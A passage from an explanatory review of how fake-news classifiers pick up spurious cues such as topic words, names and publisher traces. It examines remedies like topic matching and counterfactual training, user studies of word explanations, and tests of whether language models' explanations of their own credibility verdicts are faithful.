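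The team had replaced every web link with a placeholder, and SHAP gave high values to pieces of that placeholder, including a dollar sign and the letters "URL". They deleted links, hashtags, emoticons and user names and retrained the model, which lowered the score to 97.8. The words with high SHAP values now included ordinary words, but also "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Nicaragua" and "Netflix". According to the team, such names were rare in the data and sometimes appeared mostly in one class. They replaced every name with its type (person, organization, location or miscellaneous) and retrained the model again, which lowered the score to 96.3.

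Removing useful cues, whether valid or spurious, should slightly lower performance on data from the training collection, so testing on other collections is more informative. The team trained classifiers on each of three collections of COVID-19 tweets and tested them on all three, before and after both changes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint (the competition) | Constraint | 98.5 | 97.0 |
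| | CTF | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| CTF | CTF | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| | Constraint | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| | COVID-19 Fake News | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.1 | 90.3 |
| | CTF | 54.2 | 52.9 |
| | Constraint | 25.4 | 66.7 |

Five of the six scores on unfamiliar data rose, and one fell slightly. The average score rose from 37 to 57. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 65.78%, is less reliable because it includes the rise from 31.0 to 41.9 as 1.29% instead of about 35%.

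Much of the gain comes from how bad the original classifiers were. Random guessing would score about 50 on these collections, and four of the six starting scores were below 32. Giving every post in Constraint the same label would score 32 to 34, so the classifiers that scored 25 and 26 there were wrong more often than right. Perhaps a cue that indicated fake posts in one collection indicated real posts in another. Miscoded labels in the original runs would produce similar numbers, and F1 scores alone can't rule that out. Even after the changes, no classifier scored above 67 on unfamiliar data.

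It is also unclear which change helped. González Silot and colleagues report results for each step only on the competition data, so the gains on other data combine the effects of removing links, hashtags and similar items with the effect of replacing names. The makers of the COVID-19 Fake News collection had already removed links, hashtags, emojis and user names, so the nine-point loss for the classifier trained and tested on that collection probably comes mostly from replacing names.

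The team also didn't run a control in which it removed the same number of random words and retrained. Removing any words might reduce overfitting and improve scores elsewhere. The result doesn't show that the SHAP list was faithful either, because the team removed whole categories of text that someone could have picked out just by reading the posts.

### Matching topics step by step

Deleting names and links leaves words like "police" in place. To test those, a researcher can match topics instead:

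1. Assign every article to a topic without looking at its label.
2. Within each topic, keep equal numbers of real and fake articles and discard the surplus.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on what remains.
4. Compute the word list again and compare it with the original one.

Language models make the first step, sorting by topic, fairly easy. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) used one to sort 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims from the fact-checking site Snopes into eight topics, and a second model for another round of labelling later.

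Before matching, the invented corpus has 300 fake and 100 real crime articles, and 200 fake and 400 real articles on other topics. Matching keeps 100 fake and 100 real crime articles, and 200 fake and 200 real articles on other topics. "Police" still occurs in 80% of the crime articles and 5% of the others.

| Topic | Articles with "police" | Fake among these | Articles without "police" | Fake among these |
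|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Other | 20 | 10 (50%) | 380 | 190 (50%) |
| All | 180 | 90 (50%) | 420 | 210 (50%) |

After matching, articles with "police" are no more likely to be fake than articles without it, so the word would get a weight of zero and drop off the list. "According to" remains predictive because it occurs in 60% of real and 30% of fake articles on every topic. It now appears in 180 real and 90 fake articles, so 33% of the articles that contain it are fake, as before.

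Matching discards 400 of the 1,000 articles, and a smaller training set can change a word list by itself, so the matched classifier should be compared with one trained on 600 articles drawn at random. Another way to get the same balance is to keep all the articles but count each fake crime article as a third of an article and each real article on other topics as half.

How well matching separates topic from credibility depends on how the topics are defined. Suppose a matched set has 100 fake and 100 real crime articles, and 70 of the fake ones but only 30 of the real ones are about murders. The word "murder" would still push predictions towards fake, even though the crime topic is balanced. Narrower topics reduce this problem but leave fewer articles in each. Matching by subject tag is impossible in the ISOT dataset, because no tag contains both real and fake articles.

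Matching articles by topic also doesn't remove traces of their publishers. *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer* (2020) introduced two collections of health news and checked that their real and fake stories had similar topics and frequent words, such as "cancer" and "heart". The paper concludes that classifiers trained on these collections are not topic classifiers. Even if that is right, the classifiers could still be using traces of the publisher to separate real stories from fake ones.

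Articles matched by topic can still differ in other ways that a classifier can use. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues compared propaganda about the war in Ukraine with mainstream articles selected by date and keyword, and the two sets covered broadly similar topics. A TF-IDF classifier still told the English articles apart with 98.5% accuracy, and RoBERTa reached 99.7%. The sets came from entirely different publishers and differed greatly in genre. More than three quarters of the propaganda consisted of opinion pieces, while the mainstream set had over six times the proportion of plain reporting. A word list from these classifiers could therefore be free of topic effects and still consist mainly of words that reflect house style or opinion writing.

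### How well does topic predict the label by itself?

A topic-only baseline is a classifier given only an article's topic. In the invented corpus, it would be right 70% of the time before matching and 50% afterwards. A score well above guessing suggests that topic words on an explanation's list may be stand-ins for credibility, though it doesn't prove that the full classifier relies on topic. The check is quick to run. Verma ran all twenty linear experiments on ISOT, including the one with the subject tag, in about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor.

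*Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024), a doctoral thesis, presents nearly the same experiment as a success. It shows that features derived from articles' topics help to separate fake from real news. Those features are useful for detection only if the topics also predict falsehood in other news; otherwise, the result is a warning about the data. *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News* (2019) treats such a pattern as a warning. Its classifier generally did better where the real and fake articles had no topics in common, which suggests that it was sorting by topic.

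Topic doesn't always predict the label. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) reports that Potthast and colleagues' classifiers, based on style or topic, separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news with 0.75 accuracy, but fake from real news with only 0.55.

A researcher who can't retrain a classifier can still balance real and fake test articles within each topic. *MANTIS* includes a Chinese test set with 75 real and 75 fake items on each of nine topics, so topic alone can't distinguish real items from fake ones. The paper's classifier, trained on English celebrity news, was right 61% of the time on this set, compared with 79% on English celebrity news. The two test sets also differ in language and kind of news, so topic may explain only part of the drop.

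### Training on edited pairs

Edited texts can also serve as training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers 65 cents per review to turn positive film reviews into negative ones or the reverse. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes.

Having workers edit reviews to reverse their sentiment breaks spurious links because the workers leave irrelevant words alone. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. If the workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 and never delete the word, the combined set has 200 reviews with "horror", half of them negative. The word no longer predicts sentiment, and the researchers don't have to identify it in advance. In the experiment, "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors for a linear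 classifier trained on either the original or the edited reviews, but not for one trained on both.

The table gives the percentage of reviews that this linear classifier and BERT judged correctly.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
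| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The middle row controls for the amount of training data. Doubling the number of ordinary reviews hardly helped the linear classifier on edited ones, so the improvement came from the edits, not the extra data. Training with edited reviews lowered the classifier's score on original reviews by less than two points.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the workers' habits, since BERT could tell edited from original reviews 77% of the time. The results on other websites are better evidence. When Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, training on pairs worked better than training on the same number of ordinary reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser variations of reviews,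 which worked better than the hand-edited ones in some settings.

News is harder because an editor can't make a false report true by changing its tone. It is easy to make a true report false, as in the financial paragraphs, but if the two versions differ only in whether profits rose by 8% or 18%, a classifier without outside information can't learn which one is true. A score near 50% on such pairs would still be useful, because it would mean that the classifier's higher score on ordinary articles came from something the pairs hold fixed, such as topic, publisher or style.

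Training on rewrites that keep the facts is more practical. *MANTIS* trained a language model on each article together with whichever of its six rewrites was hardest for the model at that point. On celebrity news, a rewrite could reverse 5.1% of the model's correct verdicts, compared with 9.1% for the same model trained without rewrites. On political news, the share fell from 11.8% to 7.5%, but that test set has only 90 articles, so the difference is about four articles. This training discourages reliance on tone, but a classifier can still rely on topic because the rewrites keep the topic and the label.

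### Giving names a separate model

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, tried to stop a classifier from relying on names while leaving them in the text. They had noticed that the link between a name and a label can change quickly. Among the posts mentioning Donald Trump in their collection of Chinese social media posts, 3% of the 29 from 2010 to 2017 were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 from 2018. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share rose from 0% of 8 posts to 89% of 95.

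During training, they ran two models side by side. One read the whole text and the other saw only the names. The combined prediction was

log-odds of fake = 0.8 × (output of the full-text model) + 0.2 × (output of the names-only model)

If a name predicts the label, the names-only model can learn that link, so the full-text model has less to gain from learning it too. After training, Zhu and colleagues discarded the names-only model and used the full-text model alone. The full-text model still receives the names as input, so it may still rely on them.

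Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on Chinese posts up to 2017 and tested them on posts from 2018, and did the same with the celebrity articles in FakeNewsNet. Macro-F1 rose in all ten comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The gains were mostly larger for the Chinese posts, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the posts' shorter length. The posts average 120 words, against 606 for the celebrity articles, so names make up more of the evidence.

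They also randomly deleted or masked some words during training, a common way to reduce overfitting, and didn't report results without this step. The separate names model may therefore account for only part of the result. In principle, the same design would work for topics, with a second model that sees only the topic.

### Adding genre, topic and persuasion as inputs

Faye and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave their propaganda classifier the topic as an input. They also added the article's genre and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and repetition. Providing the topic separately reduces the need to infer it from words such as "police". They compared this model with one that used only a numerical summary of the text, on English articles divided in four ways.

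| Test articles | Accuracy with added features | Accuracy with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| New sources | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| New political leanings | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| New credibility ratings | 79.5% | 20.5% |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features make the classifier more robust, since the text-only model did very badly on two of the splits. But about 79.5% of the test articles were propaganda, so labeling every article propaganda would match or beat every score in the table, on both accuracy and F1. The text-only model apparently gave every article in a split the same label, which was propaganda in two splits and the rarer label in the other two. The added features kept the model from giving every article the rarer label, but they didn't raise its scores above that simple baseline.

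This also weakens the model's SHAP comparison, in which persuasion features mattered most on the credibility split, because the model may have learned little of use. A score that weights both classes equally, such as macro-F1, would show whether the added features helped the model detect propaganda.

### When names and topics carry the claim

Names and topics are sometimes part of what makes a report true or false. One post that González Silot and colleagues examined reads "Bolivia approved the use of chlorine dioxide amid the fight against covid-19." SHAP gave "Bolivia" a lot of weight, which they considered a bias. But if a location marker replaces "Bolivia", nobody can check the claim, because it may be true of one country and false of another.

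Removing the name hardly matters for a small classifier with no knowledge of the world, since it couldn't have checked the claim anyway. But a large language model may have learned which countries approved the treatment, and a system that searches for evidence needs the name for its query. For these systems, it makes more sense to keep the name and either reduce the classifier's reliance on it during training, as Zhu and colleagues did, or measure that reliance by swapping names.

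Topic matching has a similar drawback, because it removes any real difference in how often topics attract false stories. It also makes the classifier's probabilities wrong for ordinary news. A classifier that was trained on the matched corpus and used only "according to" would give a crime article with the phrase a 33% probability of being fake. In a news feed where 6% of crime stories are false, the correct figure is about 3%, because the phrase halves the odds. An editor who knows the rate for each topic can correct the probability afterwards, and can then see how much of the suspicion comes from the topic and how much from the article.

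## Do word explanations help people notice a spurious cue?

Editing articles and retraining classifiers takes a lot of work, so people often judge a news classifier only by the words its explanations highlight. Experiments suggest that these words can expose a cue obviously unrelated to the task, such as a word from a message header. People are much worse at noticing cues they don't already suspect. The experiments on news mostly measured trust and accuracy, and none of those described here tested whether readers can tell that a topic word is spurious.

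### Header words in newsgroup posts

The best evidence in favour of word explanations comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Its classifier sorted posts from online discussion groups into atheism and Christianity, and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

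To test how well the classifier had learned the subject itself, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each side. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on these pages. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, was more accurate on the web pages (69.0%) but less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%). Choosing between the two by their accuracy on the held-out posts would therefore have meant picking the worse classifier.

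The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, which classifier would work better in the real world. The participants knew a little about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with up to six important words per post for each classifier. In all four versions of the experiment, each with 100 participants, people were good at identifying the better classifier. They did best when LIME supplied the words and the posts covered a wide range of important words.

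In a second experiment, ten people marked words for removal from the worse classifier, based on ten explained posts. The researchers retrained it separately for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants had never seen those pages. With the better way of choosing posts, participants removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the participants picked 174 of them. Each round took a person less than four minutes.

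Neither experiment included a group that saw the posts without any explanation, so we can't tell exactly how much the highlighted words helped. They probably helped a lot, since Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem.

It's less clear that the result applies to news, because the label in this task was itself a topic. Words about religion were therefore legitimate cues, and anybody can see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. In credibility classification, words about the subject are the most likely to be spurious cues, and few readers know which words the classifier should use instead. The paper's computer simulations assume that users can recognize untrustworthy words, which is in doubt for news.

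In a third experiment, which used photographs, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize wolves by the snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned the background as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier. Some of the change may come from asking the same students the same questions twice, but snow, like "Host", is easy to dismiss as irrelevant once someone points it out.

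### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know which cue to look for. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. A model counted as spurious if adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

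The team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog breed classifiers. It warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw heatmaps of important pixels, scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

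| | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who weren't warned, because none led them to reject the spurious model. This slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps and concept scores, which lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. Even among people who were warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the spurious model, and that method requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance.

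*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had found similar uncertainty among users when a model relied on the background in images of birds and dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But people can fail to notice the necessary information even when an explanation contains it.

All of this work used images, and some of its lessons carry over to text better than others. One that carries over well is that people can notice a cue only if it occurs in the examples they inspect. If an outlet's name appears in 1% of articles, a reader who checks 20 random articles has only an 18% chance of seeing it. An averaged list covers more articles but ranks such names lower.

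Diffuse cues are probably also a problem in both images and text. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blurred background. In news, the closest equivalent to the blurred background is a house style or topic that shows in hundreds of words, none of which stands out.

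False alarms may be less of a problem for word lists than for heatmaps. On dog photographs, the heatmaps matched the ideal map almost as well when the model did not use the tag (0.73 to 0.81) as when it relied on it (0.71 to 0.88). By contrast, most of the SHAP methods used to produce word lists assign little or no importance to a word the classifier does not use.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested directly whether explanations help people learn what a text classifier uses. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a detector of fake reviews less confident. Those who had seen the weights of a linear classifier lowered its confidence more than those who had seen no explanation. For BERT, highlighting words in individual reviews didn't help, but an overall list of word weights from a linear model that imitated BERT did.

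This is a point in favour of averaged lists over highlighted articles. *ExSum* (2022) notes that people generalize from single explanations, so someone who sees "not" highlighted a few times will conclude that the model relies on it in general. An averaged list at least bases that generalization on more texts. But the participants in Arora and colleagues' study only had to learn which words affected the detector's output, and they could do that equally well whether the words were valid cues or accidents of the data.

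### Experiments with news readers

For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues recruited 220 people and kept the data from 201. Each participant went through a queue of headlines, half of them fake, until they had shared 12 they believed. One group worked alone and another saw an AI assistant's predictions. Three more groups saw predictions with word heatmaps, with scores for related articles and their sources, or with both. The researchers arranged the queue so that the assistant was right 75% of the time.

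The word-heatmap group trusted the assistant least. They estimated its accuracy at 46% on average, compared with 53% in the group with predictions only and 59% in the group with article and source scores. They also agreed with it on 51% of stories, against about 70% in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues consider this an appropriate loss of trust in an assistant that seemed to classify news by keywords.

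The results can also be read less favorably for heatmaps, because every group underestimated the assistant's accuracy and the word-heatmap group's estimate was furthest from the true 75%. The agreement figure is also ambiguous because it counted only stories whose predictions the participant had opened. The group with heatmaps alone engaged with predictions significantly less than the group with all the explanations, which may account for part of the gap. Since the assistant was equally accurate in every group, the experiment can't show whether heatmaps lower trust more when a classifier is less accurate.

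The heatmaps also didn't help people predict the assistant's verdicts. About 64% of the word-heatmap group wrote that the assistant used keywords, compared with 18% of those who saw only predictions. But when the heatmap group had to guess its verdicts on the last four stories, they were right 55% of the time, the lowest of any group and barely better than chance. The heatmaps showed attention weights, which may not have accurately reflected how the assistant reached its verdicts, so the poor guesses weren't necessarily the readers' fault.

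People who had all the explanations shared true stories 75% of the time, compared with 68% for people working alone, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the predictions. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) also found that explanations had limited effects, in a study of 180 people using automated fact-checkers.

Highlights can also make people trust a system more. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists on eight news items. The AI system was simulated, and two of its verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. Another also saw a readability rating and highlights of evidence and emotional language, which the researchers had added by hand. The third saw short written explanations.

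Across the three versions, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% before they saw the verdict to 82% afterwards, while the journalists' hardly changed (88% and 89%). Crowdworkers who saw written explanations were about as accurate as the journalists, but those who saw highlights were still significantly less accurate. Both kinds of explanation raised the crowdworkers' trust. Crowdworkers also followed wrong verdicts more often than journalists did, but the main results don't break this down by version, so they don't show that the highlights were responsible.

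The rise in trust is the most relevant result for word lists. People who knew the answers, rather than a classifier, had chosen the highlights to look meaningful, and readers trusted the system more when it displayed them. The researchers at Texas A&M had found the opposite with heatmaps that often looked like nonsense. Together, the two studies suggest that readers respond to how sensible the highlighted words look, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is tentative.

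*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examined a deception-detection experiment from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). LIME heatmaps reliably improved people's decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Perhaps highlighting any words makes people read more carefully.

### Why topic words are hard to judge

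A reader can easily explain why "surveillance" would point to fake news, since conspiracy sites write about it so often. If the list had "surveillance" pointing to real news, the same reader could say that investigative reporters cover it. "Senator" could suggest sober political reporting or a partisan attack. Because a reader can find a reasonable explanation for either direction, finding one is almost no evidence that the cue is valid.

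The title of *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) gives an example of the problem from deceptive reviews. A reviewer might name the city because they invented the hotel stay and know nothing about the room, or because they were there.

"Reuters ) -" and "com/", from the WELFake lists, are different because few people would argue that a fragment of a dateline or web address makes a story true or false. Other publisher traces are much harder to spot. "Said" and the names of weekdays helped identify Reuters articles in ISOT, but a reader who didn't know how that corpus was built would probably see them as signs of careful reporting.

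As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a classifier is equally likely to be sound or to rely on topic. A sound classifier produces a sensible-looking list 80% of the time, and one that relies on topic does so 70% of the time. Seeing a sensible list then raises the chance that the classifier is sound from 50% to only 53% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7)). If the alternative is instead a classifier that relies on datelines, and its lists look sensible only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 89%.

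Purificato, Shahania and De Luca (2022), in *Tell Me Why It's Fake*, designed an interface that uses SHAP values to increase non-experts' trust in a fake-news detector. In one of their examples, the detector labelled a false report about a shooting as real and treated it partly as a health story, probably because the text mentioned wounds and critical injuries. Readers can easily see that the article isn't about health. They would find it much harder to notice a problem if the detector had identified the topic correctly and then counted that topic as evidence of truth.

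The claim that readers struggle with topic words is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a news classifier that relied on topic with one that didn't. Researchers could test it fairly easily by training one classifier on an ordinary corpus and another on a topic-matched version, then asking readers to choose between their word lists. They could also show some readers the same list with "real" and "fake" swapped. If those readers found the swapped list just as convincing, their judgment of what looks reasonable would be useless as a check. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends testing explanation methods in a similar way, on models guaranteed to rely on known features.

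An editor who suspects a word can look at the classifier's mistakes instead of the word's meaning. *UNMASK* (2026) screens a suspected cue by taking examples that contain it but have the opposite label from the one it suggests. It then checks whether the classifier gives them the suggested label more often than it does when the cue is absent. In the invented corpus where most crime stories were fake, a classifier that used only "police" would label as fake all 100 real articles that contain the word and none of the 400 that don't.

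The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether "police" sounds credible. But it shows only that errors correlate with the word, which is why *UNMASK* follows it with edited texts. A valid cue can also produce such errors. For example, a classifier that relied on "according to" would tend to misclassify fake articles that contain the phrase.

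## Are the explanations that language models give of their own verdicts better evidence?

Large language models can rate news without training on labelled articles and can explain their ratings in ordinary prose. These explanations are easier to read than a SHAP list but are no better as evidence of what a verdict depends on. In one direct comparison on short texts, removing each word in turn found a decisive word nearly three times as often as asking the model did. Explanations that cite retrieved documents are easier to check, but the verdict then depends on which documents the model retrieves and relies on.

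A language model writes one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. If someone asks for a rating and the words behind it, the model writes the rating and then the words. SHAP gets its values by hiding words and recording how the output changes. A model doesn't run this test when it explains itself, so the words it names need not have affected the rating.

The words a model cites may still be the right ones. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the same network produces the verdict and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the verdict. But a model's training data also includes many human complaints about unreliable websites, and the model can reproduce these whether or not they influenced its verdict. Siwek and colleagues likewise warn that a generated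 justification may support a correct verdict with incorrect reasoning.

### How six models rated 2,286 news outlets

The most detailed study of such explanations for news is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). It tested two Llama models (3.1 405B and 4 Maverick), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3, all now well behind the best models. Each model classified news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, without being given a definition of either term. NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites, rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

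The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick labeled 35% of these unreliable, and GPT-4o mini labeled 32% unreliable. On 916 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check also rates, the models were often over 90% accurate when the outlet had high or low credibility. They disagreed about the middle group, and Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini called most of those outlets unreliable.

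Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language. They don't take the errors as a sign of partisan preference.

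Each model also gave three sets of keywords for every outlet: words justifying the rating, homepage words that had supposedly determined it, and words summarizing the page. For unreliable outlets, the supposedly decisive words often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while words such as "local news" and "scientific" were more typical of reliable outlets. The justifying words for unreliable outlets included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", which mostly restate the verdict.

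"Trump" and "biden" are topic words, much like those on the SHAP lists, but they don't necessarily show that the models penalize political subjects. The summary keywords for reliable and unreliable outlets overlapped a lot, which suggests that both kinds of homepage covered similar subjects. If "trump" was common on both but the models cited it mainly for unreliable outlets, its presence alone can't explain the ratings. The models may have responded to how the pages discussed Trump, or they may have produced a rating for some other reason and then picked words that seemed to fit it.

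The second possibility is plausible because the prompt has the model give its rating first and the keywords afterwards, so the keywords were not steps in reaching the rating. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), prints the prompt in full.

The researchers scored each keyword by the average political leaning of the outlets it described. Right-leaning keywords appeared almost exclusively with unreliable outlets, but this is weaker evidence of bias than the errors are. If most right-leaning outlets in the sample really were unreliable, a model that always agreed with NewsGuard would show the same pattern.

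The homepages may have mattered little. In another test, the models were given only each outlet's web address, and Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Giving every outlet the same rating would score at most about 0.68. The models evidently had prior information about many of the outlets. They may still have used the homepages when given them, but if a model would give the same rating from the address alone, no word on the page is necessary for that rating.

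The prompt offered only two ratings, with no option for insufficient information. In an earlier audit of eight models, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information.

### Comparing the models with people

Loru and colleagues also had 50 Italian speakers and a team of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Both chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both assessed, the agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also 77% of those that people had judged reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relationship with NewsGuard's, so disagreeing with them doesn't count much against the agents.

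The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. But the agents ranked the criteria before reading anything except the web address, so their ranking only shows what Gemini generates when asked how to judge news in general. Different criteria could have decided a particular verdict.

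Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and learned statistical patterns rather than apply standards to the content. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. In an earlier version of the paper, they stated as fact that such associations replace contextual reasoning. Sapienza University's summary of the published paper, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, is just as firm. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea into a general theory in which language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs.

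The published paper's "may" is better supported. The paper describes the keywords as indirect evidence, and its main text reports no experiment that removes a named keyword and gets a new rating. A general theory of language models can't replace that experiment, because it doesn't show whether "vaccines" affected any particular outlet's rating. The comparison with people has the same weakness, since people's stated criteria are also self-explanations.

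### Removing the word a model names

The missing experiment is simple and needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Ask the model for a verdict on an article and for the word that mattered most.
2. Replace that word with a placeholder and ask for a verdict again in a new session, where the model can't see its earlier answer.
3. Do the same with random words of similar frequency.
4. Over many articles, compare how often the verdict changes.

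As in deletion tests of SHAP lists, the random words show how much of the effect comes merely from damaging the text.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy developed a version of this test for five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They asked each model to list every word it needed to classify a text, replaced those words with "REDACTED", and had the model classify the text again, allowing it to answer "unknown". The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text. They also tested explanations in which the model did the redacting itself, and others in which it made a small edit meant to reverse its verdict.

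The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For the sentiment of film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two of the four tasks, neither of which was sentiment. Rewording the request made little difference. A newsroom therefore can't assume that a model that faithfully explains its verdicts on film reviews will do the same for news.

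In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two models based on Llama 2 to name the single most important word for each verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers redacted that word.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 14.0% |
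| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Topic of news articles | 24.8% | 18.5% |

These rates are low partly because removing one word often can't change a verdict. To find the most influential word, Doi and colleagues redacted every word in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. On 1,000 tweets, removing that word changed 34.2% of the smaller model's verdicts, compared with 12.4% for the word the model had named. The comparison favors the measured word, because it was selected by redaction and then tested the same way. But 34.2% is also close to the highest rate any choice of word could reach, and the model's own choices achieved only a little over a third of that.

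Training can improve these explanations, but not always. When Doi and colleagues trained the smaller model to name the words they had measured, its score rose from 12.0% to 30.0% on tweets but fell from 24.8% to 19.9% on news topics. The larger model's score on news topics rose from 18.5% to 28.1%. Both models are old and small, so current ones may explain themselves better, but confirming this would require running the same test on them.

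Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A newsroom that normally asks only for a rating should therefore check that the model gives the same rating when it is also asked for an explanation. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations.

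### Can self-explanations be useful anyway?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a different test. Other language models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore contain information about a model's behaviour.

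However, an explanation can improve such predictions without naming the actual cause. Suppose a model rates articles from one tabloid as unreliable because of the tabloid's name, but its explanation gives sensational language as the reason. Anyone who believes the explanation will predict many verdicts correctly, because the tabloid's articles are usually sensational, but will be wrong when it prints a sober report.

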